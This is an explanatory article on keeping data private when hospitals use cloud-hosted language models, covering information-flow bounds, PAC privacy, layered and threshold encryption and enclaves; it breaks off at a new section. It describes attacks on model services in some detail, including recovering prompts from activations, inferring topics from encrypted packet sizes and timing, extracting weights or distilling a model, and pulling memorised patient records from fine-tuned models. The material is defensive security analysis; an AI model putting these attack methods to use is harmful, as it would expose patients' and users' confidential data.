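# Bounding What an AI Computation Can Reveal: Homomorphic Encryption, Differential Privacy and Secure Partitioning

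## Who can learn what from an AI computation

Privacy-preserving computation is the part of computer security concerned with getting useful results from sensitive data while limiting what anyone learns about the data. Data can leak at rest on a disk, in transit across a network, or in use while a processor works on it. Engineers have good ways to protect data at rest and in transit, but data in use is the hardest to protect. In current practice, according to the *UN Handbook on Privacy-Preserving Computation Techniques* (2023), a server decrypts data before computing on it, and whoever controls the server can then copy it.

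Large language models, the programs behind chat assistants, mostly run on remote machines, so users send their data to the model.

### A hospital, a model and a cloud

A hospital wants help with a patient's note but has no language model of its own. It sends the note over the internet to a model that another company, the model provider, has fine-tuned (trained further) on other patients' records. The provider runs the model on machines rented from a cloud operator. Two more parties matter, although neither takes part in the exchange: the people whose records were used in the fine-tuning, and an outsider who can watch the network between the hospital and the cloud, such as an internet provider or somebody on the same wifi.

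Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by a security company and the developer of the Claude models, describes nearly the same arrangement. The data owner (here the hospital) wants to keep the prompt and the answer from everyone else, and the model owner wants to do the same with the model. The cloud operator wants to assure both of them that it can't read any of these. These goals are hard to meet because an ordinary model computation multiplies the numbers of the input by the numbers of the model, and the processor needs both in readable form.

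### What happens to the note

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model is a list of numbers called weights, and the largest models have hundreds of billions to a few trillion of them. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every customer. To process the note, the computer turns each token into a row of numbers and combines these rows with the weights, layer after layer. The intermediate results, called activations or hidden states, are specific to that note.

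A language model answers a prompt in two phases, prefill and decoding. In prefill, the machine runs all the prompt's tokens through the layers together and stores intermediate results for reuse. In decoding, it produces the answer one token at a time. Each step computes a score for every token in the vocabulary, then the system picks one, appends it to the text, and runs the next step on the longer text. Decoding affects the overhead of any protection, because an answer of 300 tokens normally takes 300 steps in sequence. It can also leak information, because many services stream tokens to the user as they are produced, which sends a series of small packets over the network.

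Those packets travel encrypted. Encryption uses a key, a string of bits, to turn readable data (plaintext) into ciphertext, which is unreadable without the decryption key. In symmetric encryption, the sender and receiver share a single key. Public-key encryption uses a pair of keys: the owner shares a public key that anyone can use to encrypt, and keeps the secret key needed to decrypt. TLS, the protocol that secures web connections, combines the two methods. The hospital and the server use public-key methods to agree on a shared key, then encrypt the traffic symmetrically, which protects the data only until the server decrypts it.

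### Three secrets

The system holds three things worth stealing: the prompt with its answer, the weights, and the training records.

The cloud operator has the easiest access to the prompt and answer, because both are unencrypted in its machines' memory. The model provider has equally easy access if its software logs requests. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a user asking a chatbot a medical question, and notes that users today rely on the operator's privacy policy. An operator could in principle sell users' names and medical conditions to insurers.

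Exposing a standard language model's activations can reveal the prompt, even though nobody can read thousands of decimals. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that, with probability one over the random starting weights, two different prompts produce different final activations, and that ordinary training does not change this. The paper also gives a procedure for recovering the prompt one token at a time, which works because the activations at each position depend only on the tokens up to that position. An attacker who has one layer's activations and can run the model tries vocabulary entries at position one until the activations match, fixes that token, and moves on to position two. For a note of 500 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, this takes at most 25 million trials, while guessing the whole note at once could take 50,000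 to the power of 500.

The proof does not cover rounding the numbers to low precision, which many deployed systems do, though billions of tests on six models turned up no two prompts with matching activations. The procedure also needs the activations at every position. The last position alone still determines the note in principle, but Nikolaou and colleagues left an efficient method for that case to later work. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) similarly describes the general problem as having exactly one correct answer that is difficult to compute efficiently. A cautious hospital should therefore assume that anyone who can see the activations can read the note.

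An outsider on the network can't decrypt TLS traffic but can still learn from the length of the messages, because a ciphertext is as long as its plaintext plus a constant. In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) recorded the sizes and timings of encrypted packets from 28 hosted models and trained classifiers to tell questions about the legality of money laundering from some 11,700 unrelated questions. They then projected the results onto traffic with 10,000 other conversations for every target. For 17 of the models, they projected that an attacker could pick out 5 to 20% of the targets without a false alarm. The attacker learns only whether a conversation is about a topic chosen in advance, not its wording. The method isn't specific to legal topics, so it could also be used to detect questions about a medical diagnosis.

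The cloud operator can copy the prompt from memory, and also the weights, which are the provider's main asset. A customer sees only the answers, but these carry information about the weights. *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of security for hosted models, describes an attack on OpenAI's production models that used the token probabilities returned by the interface. The attack cost under $20 and recovered only one layer, which turns the last activations into token scores. A competitor may not need the weights if it can train its own model on the answers, a technique called distillation. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three other AI laboratories of distilling Claude through more than 16 million exchanges from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

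The training records are the easiest secret to overlook because they never leave the provider, but the answers of a model trained on them can still reveal what they contain. Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026), in *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, ran the experiment closest to the hospital's case. They further trained an open model on 378,035 identifiable notes from 26,948 family-practice patients, then queried it as attackers with increasing knowledge of a patient. Attackers who knew only details such as age, gender and occupation recovered sensitive diagnoses at about the rate expected by chance. Attackers who knew what an appointment reminder might contain (name, date of birth, visit date, doctor, practice) did far better, and in 95.9% of their cases the generated note contained at least 30 consecutive tokens from the patient's real notes.

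The model also leaked diagnoses. Among outputs that mentioned abortion, its text separated patients with an abortion on record from those without one at an AUROC of 0.91, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For HIV, the AUROC was 0.82. Ronaghi and colleagues found that the model did much worse on matched patients whose notes were not in the training data, so most of the signal came from memorisation rather than inference. Some of the copying is less alarming than it looks, because 36% of the copied tokens were template text. The test conditions were also unusual, since the notes contained real names, every patient had at least one sensitive diagnosis, and the model had not had the further training that turns a raw model into a chat product. The results therefore show that such leaks can happen, but they don't estimate how much a typical service would leak.

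De-identifying the records first would help, though perhaps less than a hospital would like. In *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model on 10,000 inpatient records from Yale's hospital system. Fine-tuning raised the accuracy of the model's first-choice diagnosis from 48.6% to 54.8%, but the model also reproduced 3,192 pieces of protected health information, mostly dates, ages and names. When the researchers read 200 overlapping outputs by hand, they found 30 identifiers that their detection software had missed. They also found 98 other sensitive details, such as a history of substance use, that fall outside the standard definition of protected health information and that a de-identification tool would not look for.

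### Seeing the computation and learning from its output

These routes address two questions that people often confuse: who can see the computation while it runs, and what the released output reveals, even to somebody who saw nothing else. The United Nations handbook calls the corresponding protections *input privacy* and *output privacy*. Input privacy means that the party doing the computing can derive neither the inputs nor the intermediate values. Output privacy means that the published results do not expose identifiable inputs beyond what their owners allow.

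Suppose a hospital sends a patient's note to a cloud-hosted model, and the note and the answer stay encrypted throughout the computation, so neither the cloud operator nor the model provider can read them. A clerk at the hospital then types in the name and last appointment of a neighbour who is in the training data. Although the encryption works correctly, the model returns the neighbour's history to the clerk.

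Suppose instead that the provider trained the model so that no single patient's record noticeably affects any answer. This protects the neighbour from the clerk, but the operator can still read today's note in memory because the training doesn't protect data that arrives afterwards.

The formal definitions also leave this gap. In secure multi-party computation, several parties jointly compute a function of inputs that they hide from one another. The guarantee, as Allen and colleagues put it, is that they reveal nothing "beyond what the output itself implies", but the output can imply a lot. *Understanding Information Disclosure from Secure Computation Output* (2022) points out that the framework does not restrict which function the parties compute, and studies average salaries as an example. If there are only two employees and their average salary is 50,000, the one who earns 40,000 can work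 out that the other earns 60,000, however good the protocol. Adding more people to the average protects each of them better.

This distinction also applies to the weights, since a sealed machine stops the operator from copying them but does not prevent distillation. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Zhao, 2025) sorts extraction attacks by whether they target a model's abilities, its training data or prompts, which are close to the three secrets listed above.

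How hard it is to hide a computation from a party depends on how that party behaves. Cryptographers call a party honest-but-curious if it follows the agreed protocol but tries to learn what it can from the messages it sees. A malicious party may also deviate from the protocol. For example, an honest-but-curious cloud operator runs the right software and reads any data it can see, while a malicious one might swap in a program that forwards every prompt to an insurance company. Allen and colleagues use this case to show that privacy depends on integrity, since a secure channel doesn't protect a prompt if the wrong program receives it. Attestation, a signed statement from the hardware about which program is running, is meant to detect such a swap. A guarantee against honest-but-curious parties can fail entirely against malicious ones, so it matters which kind a scheme was designed to resist.

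Four layers of protection bear on the hospital's problem.

- Layered encryption wraps data in more than one encryption, under keys that different parties can hold, so that one stolen key or one breached machine need not expose it.
- Homomorphic encryption lets the cloud compute on the encrypted note without the key and return an encrypted answer.
- Differential privacy adds randomness to a computation so that adding or removing one record changes the probability of any output by at most a set amount.
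- Secure partitioning divides the computation, running the sensitive parts in a protected place, such as a sealed-off region of a processor, and the rest elsewhere.

Only differential privacy addresses what the output reveals. The other three restrict who can see the data or the computation. The United Nations handbook concludes that no known technique solves the whole problem and a complete system has to combine several, which requires understanding how their different definitions of privacy fit together.

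### Lampson's confinement problem

Lampson (1973) described this problem long before language models existed, in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*. The paper considers a customer who gives confidential data to a service, which is a program written by someone else. The service may do the job badly, which leaves the customer with wrong results as evidence, or it may leak the data to its owner, generally without any sign. Lampson called the task of running a program so that it cannot leak data in this way the "confinement problem".

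Some of the leaks Lampson described are obvious, such as a service writing the data to a file that its owner can read later. The service can also encode data in the amount of its bill, because the owner needs a copy. It can open and close files in a pattern that another program detects by trying to open them. It can also vary how heavily it loads the machine, so that a program running alongside can decode the message from the system's speed. Lampson sorted these into storage channels, legitimate channels such as the bill, and covert channels, which nobody intended for communication. The packet timings of a streamed answer resemble covert channels, but they can leak information even if no one at the model provider intends to send anything.

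Lampson's first rule is that a confined program must keep no memory from one call to the next. A model that its provider fine-tunes on customers' notes breaks this rule, and can reveal records it has memorised. His second rule is that a confined program may call only programs that are themselves confined or that the customer trusts. Lampson granted that the trusted programs had to include the supervisor (roughly, the operating system). In the hospital's case, the supervisor belongs to the cloud operator, whom the hospital would rather not have to trust. Lampson also set aside the problem of protecting a service from its customer, which includes keeping a model's weights secret. His untrusted party was a program's owner, whereas some current proposals would encrypt an AI because the AI itself is untrusted.

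Lampson proposed that the customer determine what a program sends through its legitimate and covert channels, and that the supervisor enforce this, if necessary by slowing the program down or generating spurious disk traffic. He accepted that this might add a lot of overhead. A customer willing to tolerate some leakage could reduce the overhead by only limiting how much the covert channels could carry. For the bill, he put the leakage at a few bits or tens of bits if the format was suitably restricted.

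## How to measure what a computation reveals

How much a ten-bit leak matters depends on what the recipient can do with those bits. Quantitative information flow, the field that measures such leaks, models a program that takes a secret input and produces an output that an observer sees. The observer knows how the program works and has a prior, meaning a probability for each possible value of the secret before seeing the output. Bounding a disclosure means proving that the output can improve the observer's position by at most a stated amount, however clever the observer is.

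### From non-interference to min-entropy leakage

The strictest requirement is non-interference, which means that the output does not depend on the secret at all, so the observer learns nothing. Checking for it shows whether anything leaks, but most useful programs fail. *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow* (Smith, 2009) gives the example of a password checker, which has to reject a wrong password and so reveals what the password is not. A hosted model's answer to the hospital also fails, because it has to depend on the note to be useful. Non-interference is still a reasonable requirement against an outsider on the network, who should learn nothing.

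Mutual information has been the usual measure of partial leaks. It is the observer's uncertainty about the secret before seeing the output, minus the average uncertainty afterwards. Uncertainty is measured by Shannon entropy, the average number of bits needed to transmit a value efficiently. If the secret is a random 32-bit number and the program reveals its last five bits, 5 bits leak and 27 remain unknown.

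Mutual information measures how much the observer learns on average, given a particular prior. Channel capacity is the largest mutual information under any prior, so it measures the most the channel could carry. This suits Lampson's malicious service, which can choose what it sends.

Mutual information can mislead because it is an average. Smith compares two programs that each receive a long random secret, here 80 bits. An all-or-nothing program prints the whole secret if it is a multiple of eight and otherwise prints 1. A partial program always prints the last 11 bits. The all-or-nothing program reveals the whole secret one time in eight, whereas an observer of the partial program has only a 1 in 2⁶⁹ chance of guessing it. Yet the partial program looks slightly worse by mutual information, at 11 bits compared with about 10.2.

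Smith therefore proposed measuring the threat directly. The vulnerability of a secret is the probability that the observer guesses it correctly in one try. Before any output, this is the probability of the secret's most likely value. Min-entropy leakage is the base-2 logarithm of the factor by which seeing the output raises this probability, averaged over the outputs. One bit of leakage doubles the chance of a correct guess, and ten bits multiply it by about a thousand. By this measure, the all-or-nothing program leaks about 77 of the 80 bits, and the partial program still leaks 11.

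Smith acknowledges that no single number covers every threat. A program that always prints all but the last three bits of the secret scores almost the same as the all-or-nothing program. The program that prints most of the bits is more dangerous if the observer may guess several times, but perhaps less dangerous if a wrong guess sets off an alarm, because its observer never knows the secret for certain.

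### The 2ⁿ bound

Min-entropy leakage gives a bound that needs no knowledge of the program, only the size of its output. An n-bit output has at most 2ⁿ possible values. Suppose that an observer who sees the output guesses the secret correctly with probability p. Somebody who sees nothing could imitate this observer by picking one of the 2ⁿ values at random, pretending that it was the output, and making the same guess. The pretence matches the real output with probability 1/2ⁿ, so the imitator succeeds with probability at least p/2ⁿ. But no one without the output can do better than the prior vulnerability V. So p/2ⁿ is at most V, and therefore:

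p ≤ 2ⁿ × V

The argument works for any prior and for programs that use randomness. It also works for goals short of learning the whole secret, such as naming the patient's diagnosis, if V is defined as the best chance of reaching that goal without seeing the output. Smith proves that the bound is exact when the program is deterministic, all secrets are equally likely and all 2ⁿ outputs can occur.

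Suppose an observer has a one-in-a-million chance of guessing a patient's record number and then sees a 10-bit answer computed from the record. The chance rises to at most 1,024 in a million, or about 0.1%.

Bits add up over repeated queries, so two 10-bit answers count as one 20-bit answer. Since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576, two such answers about a million equally likely secrets raise the bound above 100%, where it no longer rules anything out. Whether an attacker can do that well depends on the questions. Smith contrasts testing one password at a time with asking whether the secret is larger than a chosen number. Both questions have one-bit answers, but 20 comparisons find the secret for certain by repeatedly halving the range, while 20 password tests raise the chance of a correct guess to only 21 in a million.

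The bound is useless for a language model's ordinary answers. With a vocabulary of 50,000, each token can carry up to 15.6 bits, so a 300-token answer can carry almost 4,700. Real text is more predictable than that, but even at one bit per token the answer would carry 300 bits, and 20 bits are enough to single out one record in a million. A bound this loose doesn't rule out the model copying a training record word for word, which Ronaghi and colleagues have observed. A useful bound on long answers has to be based on how the program computes them.

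### When one bit is the diagnosis

A program can reveal a sensitive fact while leaking only a small fraction of a bit. Suppose an observer puts the chance that a patient has HIV at 1 in 200, and a program then truthfully reveals whether the patient has it. Before the output, the observer would guess "no" and be right 99.5% of the time. Afterwards the observer is right every time, so the min-entropy leakage is 0.007 bits. The mutual information is about 0.045 bits. Revealing whether the patient's note has an even or odd number of words would leak a full bit by both measures if the observer thought the two equally likely, even though that fact is harmless.

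For a patient who has HIV, the output "yes" raises the observer's estimate from 0.5% to certainty, a factor of 200. This is consistent with the rule that one bit can at most double the chance of success, because that bound averages over outputs and "yes" comes up only once in 200 cases. A bound on the average therefore doesn't protect every individual patient.

*Measuring Information Leakage using Gain Functions* (Chatzikokolakis, Alvim and colleagues, 2013) accounts for how important the leaked information is. A gain function assigns a value to each guess the attacker could make, for each possible secret. *On the Compositionality of Quantitative Information Flow* (2016) explains that min-entropy leakage is the special case in which only guessing the exact secret has any value. An analyst can instead assign a high value to guessing a diagnosis and none to guessing the word count. The imitation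 argument still holds as long as no gain is negative, so revealing n bits multiplies the attacker's expected gain by at most 2ⁿ. Choosing the values still requires knowing what would hurt the patient.

### Length, timing and token counts

The 2ⁿ bound holds only if n counts everything the observer can see. Suppose the hospital asks for a yes or no with a short explanation, and an outsider sees only encrypted traffic. If the explanation can be 1 to 1,000 tokens long, its length alone can carry almost 10 bits.

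*Time Will Tell* (Zhang, Saileshwar and Lie, 2024) describes an attack that uses token counts to infer how a model classified an input. A model takes nearly constant time per token, so the total response time reveals roughly how many tokens it produced, even if the service sends the whole answer at once. Models also tend to write longer explanations for some classifications than for others. An attacker who knows the task can first learn these tendencies by using the service as an ordinary customer. Against GPT-4o on OpenAI's servers, timing alone revealed the classification with a success rate of 74.7%. A hospital that asks whether a note suggests a particular disease would expose the answer in the same way if "yes" usually came with a longer explanation than "no".

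Streaming also reveals a sequence of packet sizes and delays. In the Whisper Leak study, McDonald and Bar Or wrote 100 versions of their question about money laundering and sent each one 100 times, adding random extra spaces so that the provider could not reuse a stored answer. They kept 20 versions out of training to test whether the classifiers could detect the topic in new wordings. They scored the classifiers by the area under the precision-recall curve, where 100% is perfect and chance was about 50%. The best classifier's score ranged from 71.2% on Amazon's Nova Lite to 100% on Mistral Large. Packet sizes usually mattered more than timing. On Mistral Large, for example, one type of classifier scored 100% from sizes alone and 64.3% from timing alone.

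The projection that an attacker could find targets among 10,000 times as many other conversations without a false alarm is weaker evidence. The researchers had at most 11,716 unrelated questions to test on, so a true false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000 could still have produced no false alarms. At that rate, an attacker who caught a fifth of the targets would get five false alarms for every catch. Microsoft also warns in its blog post *Whisper Leak: A novel side-channel cyberattack on remote language models* (2025) that the volume and diversity of the data limit these projections. On the other hand, the classifiers kept improving with more training data, and the researchers did not test longer conversations, which probably leak more.

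In a follow-up study, *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) tried to infer other things from encrypted traffic, including the kind of task and the model in use. They recorded 60,000 exchanges with ten models on their own server, using 60 prompts in six categories such as summarisation, coding and mathematical reasoning. From the encrypted responses alone, their classifiers identified the category of unseen prompts 67.4% of the time, against 16.7% by chance. (The paper's abstract gives a higher average, 76.7%.) The attacker knew that every prompt belonged to one of the six categories, which made the task easier than it would be with open traffic. The categories were also kinds of task rather than diagnoses.

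Pouryousef and colleagues also estimated the leakage in bits. Identifying one of ten equally likely models takes 3.32 bits, and the sizes of packet bursts revealed 3.02 of them. Although the number is large, this is probably the less worrying result for the hospital, because its choice of model may not be secret.

*When Speculation Spills Secrets* (Wei, Abdulrazzag and colleagues, 2024) reports the closest test to the hospital's situation. Many services use speculative decoding, in which a cheap method drafts several tokens and the large model checks them together. When the draft is right, several tokens leave in one packet, so the packet sizes show which parts of the answer were easy to predict. The researchers trained a classifier to identify which of 50 questions about diseases, taken from a medical dataset, a user had asked. With the model's randomness set low, the classifier was right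 77.6% to 100% of the time, depending on the drafting method, against 2% by chance. With more randomness, the weakest result fell to 24%. These tests assumed that the attacker had the exact list of questions, but attackers who trained on stand-in questions about common diseases still recovered the disease or symptom 20 to 40% of the time, against 2 to 6% by chance.

### What it costs to hide the traffic

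Providers can pad packets, send tokens in batches or add fake packets. Measurements of these defenses show that moving from partial protection to near non-interference adds a lot of overhead.

| Defence | Effect on the attack | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Random padding | Score down from 97.5% to 92.9% (McDonald and Bar Or); accuracy down by 70% (Wei and colleagues) | Up to 8.7 times the data (Wei and colleagues) |
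| Batches of five tokens | Score down from 98.2% to 94.8% (McDonald and Bar Or) | Text appears in chunks |
| Fake packets | Score down from 98.1% to 93.3% (McDonald and Bar Or) | 2 to 3 times the traffic |
| Fixed-size packets | Accuracy down by 98% (Wei and colleagues) | 230 times the data in each packet |

The Whisper Leak rows are for GPT-4o-mini, on which the defences worked unusually poorly. For most of the other models McDonald and Bar Or tested, batching five or more tokens removed most of the risk.

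OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral and xAI had deployed protections by November 2025. Microsoft tested random padding on its Azure service against its own topic classifier, and judged that the padding had reduced the attack to a level that was no longer a practical risk. But that test doesn't cover attacks built differently. *NetEcho* (2025) studied the defences in seven real deployments and reports an average success rate of 95% at recovering whole conversations from encrypted traffic.

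Rounding answer lengths up to a few fixed sizes limits how many lengths an observer can tell apart, whereas random padding only makes them harder to distinguish. If a service sends each answer in one piece, pads it to one of four sizes and releases it at a time fixed by that size, an outsider sees one of four outcomes. By the 2ⁿ bound, each answer then reveals at most 2 bits, whatever attack the outsider uses. However, every answer takes as long as the longest one in its size class, and the bits still add up over many answers.

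Fixed response times slow down most requests because they have to be long enough to cover the slow cases. *Mirage* (2026) addresses a leak between customers of the same service. Many services store the intermediate results of recent prompts and reuse them when a new prompt begins in the same way, so the first token arrives sooner. A stranger can therefore send a guessed opening and learn from the delay whether somebody else has recently sent it. To limit the slowdown, *Mirage* delays only requests that look like part of an attack, making them take as long as the 97th percentile of requests with no stored results to reuse. Padding to the average would add less delay, but faster schemes that tried to imitate the normal spread of delays left differences among the slowest responses that an attacker could still exploit.

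### PAC privacy: noise for a black box

Counting outputs gives a bound without looking inside the program, but it fails for long outputs. *PAC Privacy* (Xiao and Devadas, 2022) presents another method that treats the program as a black box. It runs the program many times on simulated data, measures how much the output varies, and adds enough random noise to hide the variation. "PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct", a term from learning theory.

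PAC privacy is defined using a probability distribution for the secret data and a criterion for a successful attack, such as identifying one patient. A computation is PAC private if no observer can meet the criterion with more than a set probability, even one who knows the distribution and the program and has unlimited computing power. Xiao and Devadas prove that the mutual information between the data and the output limits how much seeing the output can improve any attack's chance of success. A single limit on mutual information therefore covers every criterion.

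In one example, the prior chance of success is 1% and the mutual information is 1 nat, or about 1.44 bits. The theorem then limits the chance of success after seeing the output to 36%, whereas min-entropy leakage of the same size would limit it to 2.7%. The gap comes from the weakness Smith identified: mutual information is an average, so it can be low even if a program occasionally reveals everything. A useful guarantee therefore needs a low limit on mutual information. A simpler version of the theorem shows that the chance of success rises by at most the square root of half the mutual information, so a limit of 0.005 nats keeps the rise to at most five percentage points.

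For a single number, the required noise can be calculated by hand. *SIMD-PAC-DB* (2026), which applies the method to databases, takes the variance s² of the result across simulated runs and adds Gaussian (bell-curve) noise with variance s²/(2B), where B is the budget in nats. This works because noise of variance σ² limits the mutual information to ½ ln(1 + s²/σ²), which is at most s²/(2σ²). Suppose the average age of a random half of a hospital's patients has a standard deviation of 2 years across draws. A budget of 0.5 nats then requires noise with a standard deviation of 2 years, and a budget of 0.005 nats requires 20 years.

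When the output contains many numbers, the method adds the most noise in the directions where the output varies most. This can greatly reduce the noise needed. When Xiao and Devadas averaged a random half of 60,000 small images, noise of size 0.28 kept the mutual information under 1 nat, while a worst-case analysis required noise of size 17.7, or 63 times as much. They also trained a small network to read handwritten digits, and adding enough noise to meet the same limit lowered its accuracy from 94.8% to 93.5%.

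A worst-case guarantee, such as differential privacy, holds for every possible dataset and needs no assumption about where the data came from. PAC privacy depends on the chosen distribution, and because the noise comes from simulation, it holds only with a chosen level of confidence. If one patient in a million has a record that would push the output far from its usual range, the average leakage can stay small while that patient is exposed. The method also fails if nobody can simulate the data. To get around this, Xiao and Devadas create the randomness deliberately by computing on a random half of the records. The guarantee then protects the choice of records, even from somebody who already knows every record.

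Several 2026 papers apply the method to language models. *PACZero* (2026) adds calibrated noise during fine-tuning, and *Private Prediction via PAC Privacy* (2026) adds it to a trained model's predictions. Long answers remain difficult because each token is a new release that depends on the tokens before it. Mutual information doesn't simply add up over several releases about the same data, but Xiao and Devadas's method of choosing the noise gives limits that do add up when each release uses independent randomness. According to *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026), earlier results for repeated queries required questions that didn't depend on previous answers, drew a new secret at every step, or let the leakage grow with the square of the number of steps. With quadratic growth, a 300-token answer would use 90,000 times the budget of a single token.

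## Layered encryption and who holds the keys

The bounds above depend on what an observer can see. Without the key, an observer can learn little more from an encrypted message than its length. This assumes limited computing power, since an observer with unlimited power could try every key. AES, the standard symmetric cipher, can use a 256-bit key, which has 2²⁵⁶ possible values. Stealing the key, or waiting until somebody uses it, is much easier than trying them all.

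In an ordinary hosted service, several keys protect the hospital's note in turn, but none protects it while the model runs.

| Stage | Key protecting the note | Who holds the key | Where the note is readable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored at the hospital | Storage key | Hospital | Hospital's computers |
| Travelling to the cloud | TLS session key | Hospital and the receiving server | Both ends of the connection |
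| Inside the model | None | Nobody | Server's memory |
| Stored in the provider's logs | Storage key | Provider or cloud operator | Any program allowed to read the logs |

### Keys that encrypt other keys

Cloud services usually protect stored data with envelope encryption, which means encrypting one key with another. Google Cloud's *Envelope encryption* describes the procedure. The hospital's software generates a data key on its own machine and encrypts the note with it. A separate key service then encrypts, or "wraps", the data key with a master key that never leaves the service, and the software stores the wrapped key next to the encrypted note. To read the note later, the software sends the wrapped key to the service, which unwraps it.

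Encrypting ("wrapping") each note's data key with a master key lets every note have its own key while the hospital guards and audits only one master key. A thief who copies the disk gets encrypted notes and wrapped keys, which are useless without the key service. However, someone who steals a login with permission to use the service doesn't need the master key, because the service will unwrap the data keys on request.

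Google Cloud's *Cloud Key Management Service encryption* describes a longer chain, in which a second key encrypts the master key for software-protected keys, a third encrypts the second, and a root key encrypts the third. Google controls all three upper keys, so they help protect against someone who steals its databases but not against Google. The company states that no employee has access to customers' unencrypted keys, but that promise depends on its internal controls, not on the encryption.

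By default, Google also owns the master key and may use the same one for several customers. A customer can instead control a master key within Google's service, or keep it in a key manager outside Google. With an external key, the hospital can refuse to unwrap any more data keys, but it can't take back notes that the cloud has already decrypted.

### When a second layer helps

Suppose a thief has a 1% chance each year of obtaining each of two keys. If the thefts are independent, the chance of obtaining both is 0.01%. If one stolen administrator password exposes both keys, the chance is still 1%, so the second layer adds no protection against that theft.

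According to Microsoft's *Double encryption*, a second layer of encryption can mitigate a configuration error, a flaw in the encryption software, or the theft of a single key. For stored data, the customer controls one key and Microsoft controls the other. For traffic between data centres, Microsoft's network hardware adds a layer around the TLS connection.

Both layers also have to cover the same data at the same time. A model provider might manage the TLS connection and the storage key, and advertise that notes are encrypted in transit and at rest. Its server removes the TLS encryption when a note arrives and applies the storage encryption only when it writes the note to disk, so an eavesdropper or a disk thief has only one layer to defeat. The provider doesn't have to defeat either layer, because the note is readable in its server's memory in between. Nesting the layers would make theft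 harder if the provider kept the keys apart, but the provider could still remove both.

Microsoft's *What is Double Key Encryption (DKE)?* describes a product that divides the keys between two parties. The Office program encrypts the part of a document's metadata that controls access, first with the customer's public key and then with one from Microsoft's cloud. Opening the document requires the private keys that match both public keys, and the customer can keep its private key on its own premises.

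The disadvantage is that Microsoft's cloud can't work on the document either. Search, online co-editing, the AI assistant Copilot and mail rules that scan attachments for malware all stop working. Microsoft recommends the product only for an organisation's most sensitive data, which it estimates at about 5% of the total. In older versions of Office, other Microsoft services could still access a document while a user had it open, unless the customer turned that off. The second key didn't prevent this because the user had already unlocked the text.

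### Releasing a key only to approved software

Double Key Encryption would also keep the hospital's note from the language model. To get an answer, the hospital has to let some program read the note or have the cloud compute on it while it stays encrypted. *Meeting in the Middle* (Magri, Marsh and Gebheim, 2026) reports that current production systems mainly let a program read the data inside a hardware enclave, a region of a processor designed so that the machine's operator cannot read its memory. According to RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, an enclave keeps its data encrypted in memory and decrypts it only when the computation requires it.

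The hospital can have its key released only when a program it has approved is running in the enclave. *Condition keys for Nitro Enclaves*, part of Amazon's AWS documentation, describes how. The enclave sends the key service a signed attestation containing a hash of the program, a short fingerprint that changes if the program does. The service refuses the request if the attestation is missing or the hash differs from the one the hospital approved. If the hashes match, the service encrypts its reply with a public key taken from the attestation. Only the enclave has the matching secret key, so the machine's operator can pass the reply along but cannot read it.

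The security of this arrangement depends on who can change the rule. AWS warns that if the owner doesn't write a policy for a key, the default policy gives the owner's account full access, including the right to decrypt. If the model provider owns the account, it can approve a different program or decrypt the note without an enclave. The hospital should therefore own the key. Even then, Amazon runs both the key service and the enclave hardware, so the two are not independent safeguards against Amazon. The hash also only identifies the approved program, so somebody still has to check that the program doesn't leak the note.

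### Splitting a key among several holders

Threshold decryption divides the secret key into shares among n holders, so no single holder owns it, and at least m of them must cooperate to decrypt anything. *Secrecy and Verifiability* (2026), an introduction to electronic voting, gives the example of five election trustees, any three of whom can decrypt the result. In a perfect scheme, two shares would reveal nothing about the others.

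A 2-of-3 split of the number 4 shows how this is possible. The arithmetic is modulo 11, so 0 follows 10. The person splitting the secret picks a random number, say 5, and adds it to the secret once for the first holder, twice for the second and three times for the third. The shares are 9, 14 and 19, which become 9, 3 and 8 modulo 11. The first two holders can find the random number by subtracting the first share from the second (3 − 9 = −6, which is 5 modulo 11). They then subtract 5 from the first share, 9, to get the secret, 4. The first holder alone learns nothing about the secret, because each possible secret from 0 to 10 fits a share of 9 with exactly one choice of random number. This method is called Shamir's secret sharing, and real systems use far larger numbers.

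Each holder uses their share to produce a partial decryption of one particular ciphertext, and a separate step combines the partial decryptions, as in the definition in *Tulva* (2026). Holders don't pool the shares themselves, because whoever collected them would have the whole key from then on. The holders can also generate the key jointly, so that nobody ever has all of it.

For homomorphic encryption, each holder also has to add random noise to its partial decryption, because others could otherwise use it to work out the holder's share of the key. *A Critical Look into Threshold Homomorphic Encryption for Private Average Aggregation* (2026) shows that the noise from all the holders adds up, so the scheme needs larger numbers to keep the result accurate. The loss of accuracy can be tiny. *Fully Homomorphic Encryption for Statistical Modeling* (2026) fitted a survival model to lymphoma data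 using CKKS, a homomorphic scheme for approximate arithmetic, with a key split among several sites that all had to take part in decryption. Every coefficient came within 1.73 × 10⁻¹² of the result computed without encryption.

This suits hospitals that want to pool their records without revealing them to each other. For a single patient's note, the hospital can keep the whole key.

Raising m makes theft harder but increases the risk of losing the data. A thief needs m shares, and the data become unreadable once n − m + 1 shares are lost. In the table, each share has an assumed 5% chance of being stolen and 5% chance of being lost, all independently.

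| Holders needed | Chance that a thief can decrypt | Chance that nobody can decrypt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| 3 of 3 | 0.01% | 14% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.00003% | 23% |

In 2025, the IACR, a professional association of cryptographers, had to void its election because a trustee lost his decryption key. Schneier's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* recounts that the association had split the key among three trustees and required all three to decrypt the result, so that no two could collude to read individual votes. In a statement quoted by the journalist Graham Turner, the association said it was adopting a 2-of-3 threshold, which lets an election survive one lost key but also lets two colluding trustees read the votes.

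A 3-of-5 split also depends on the key holders being independent. If all five work for the model provider and follow the same manager's orders, the split gives the hospital no protection from the provider.

### Separating identity from content

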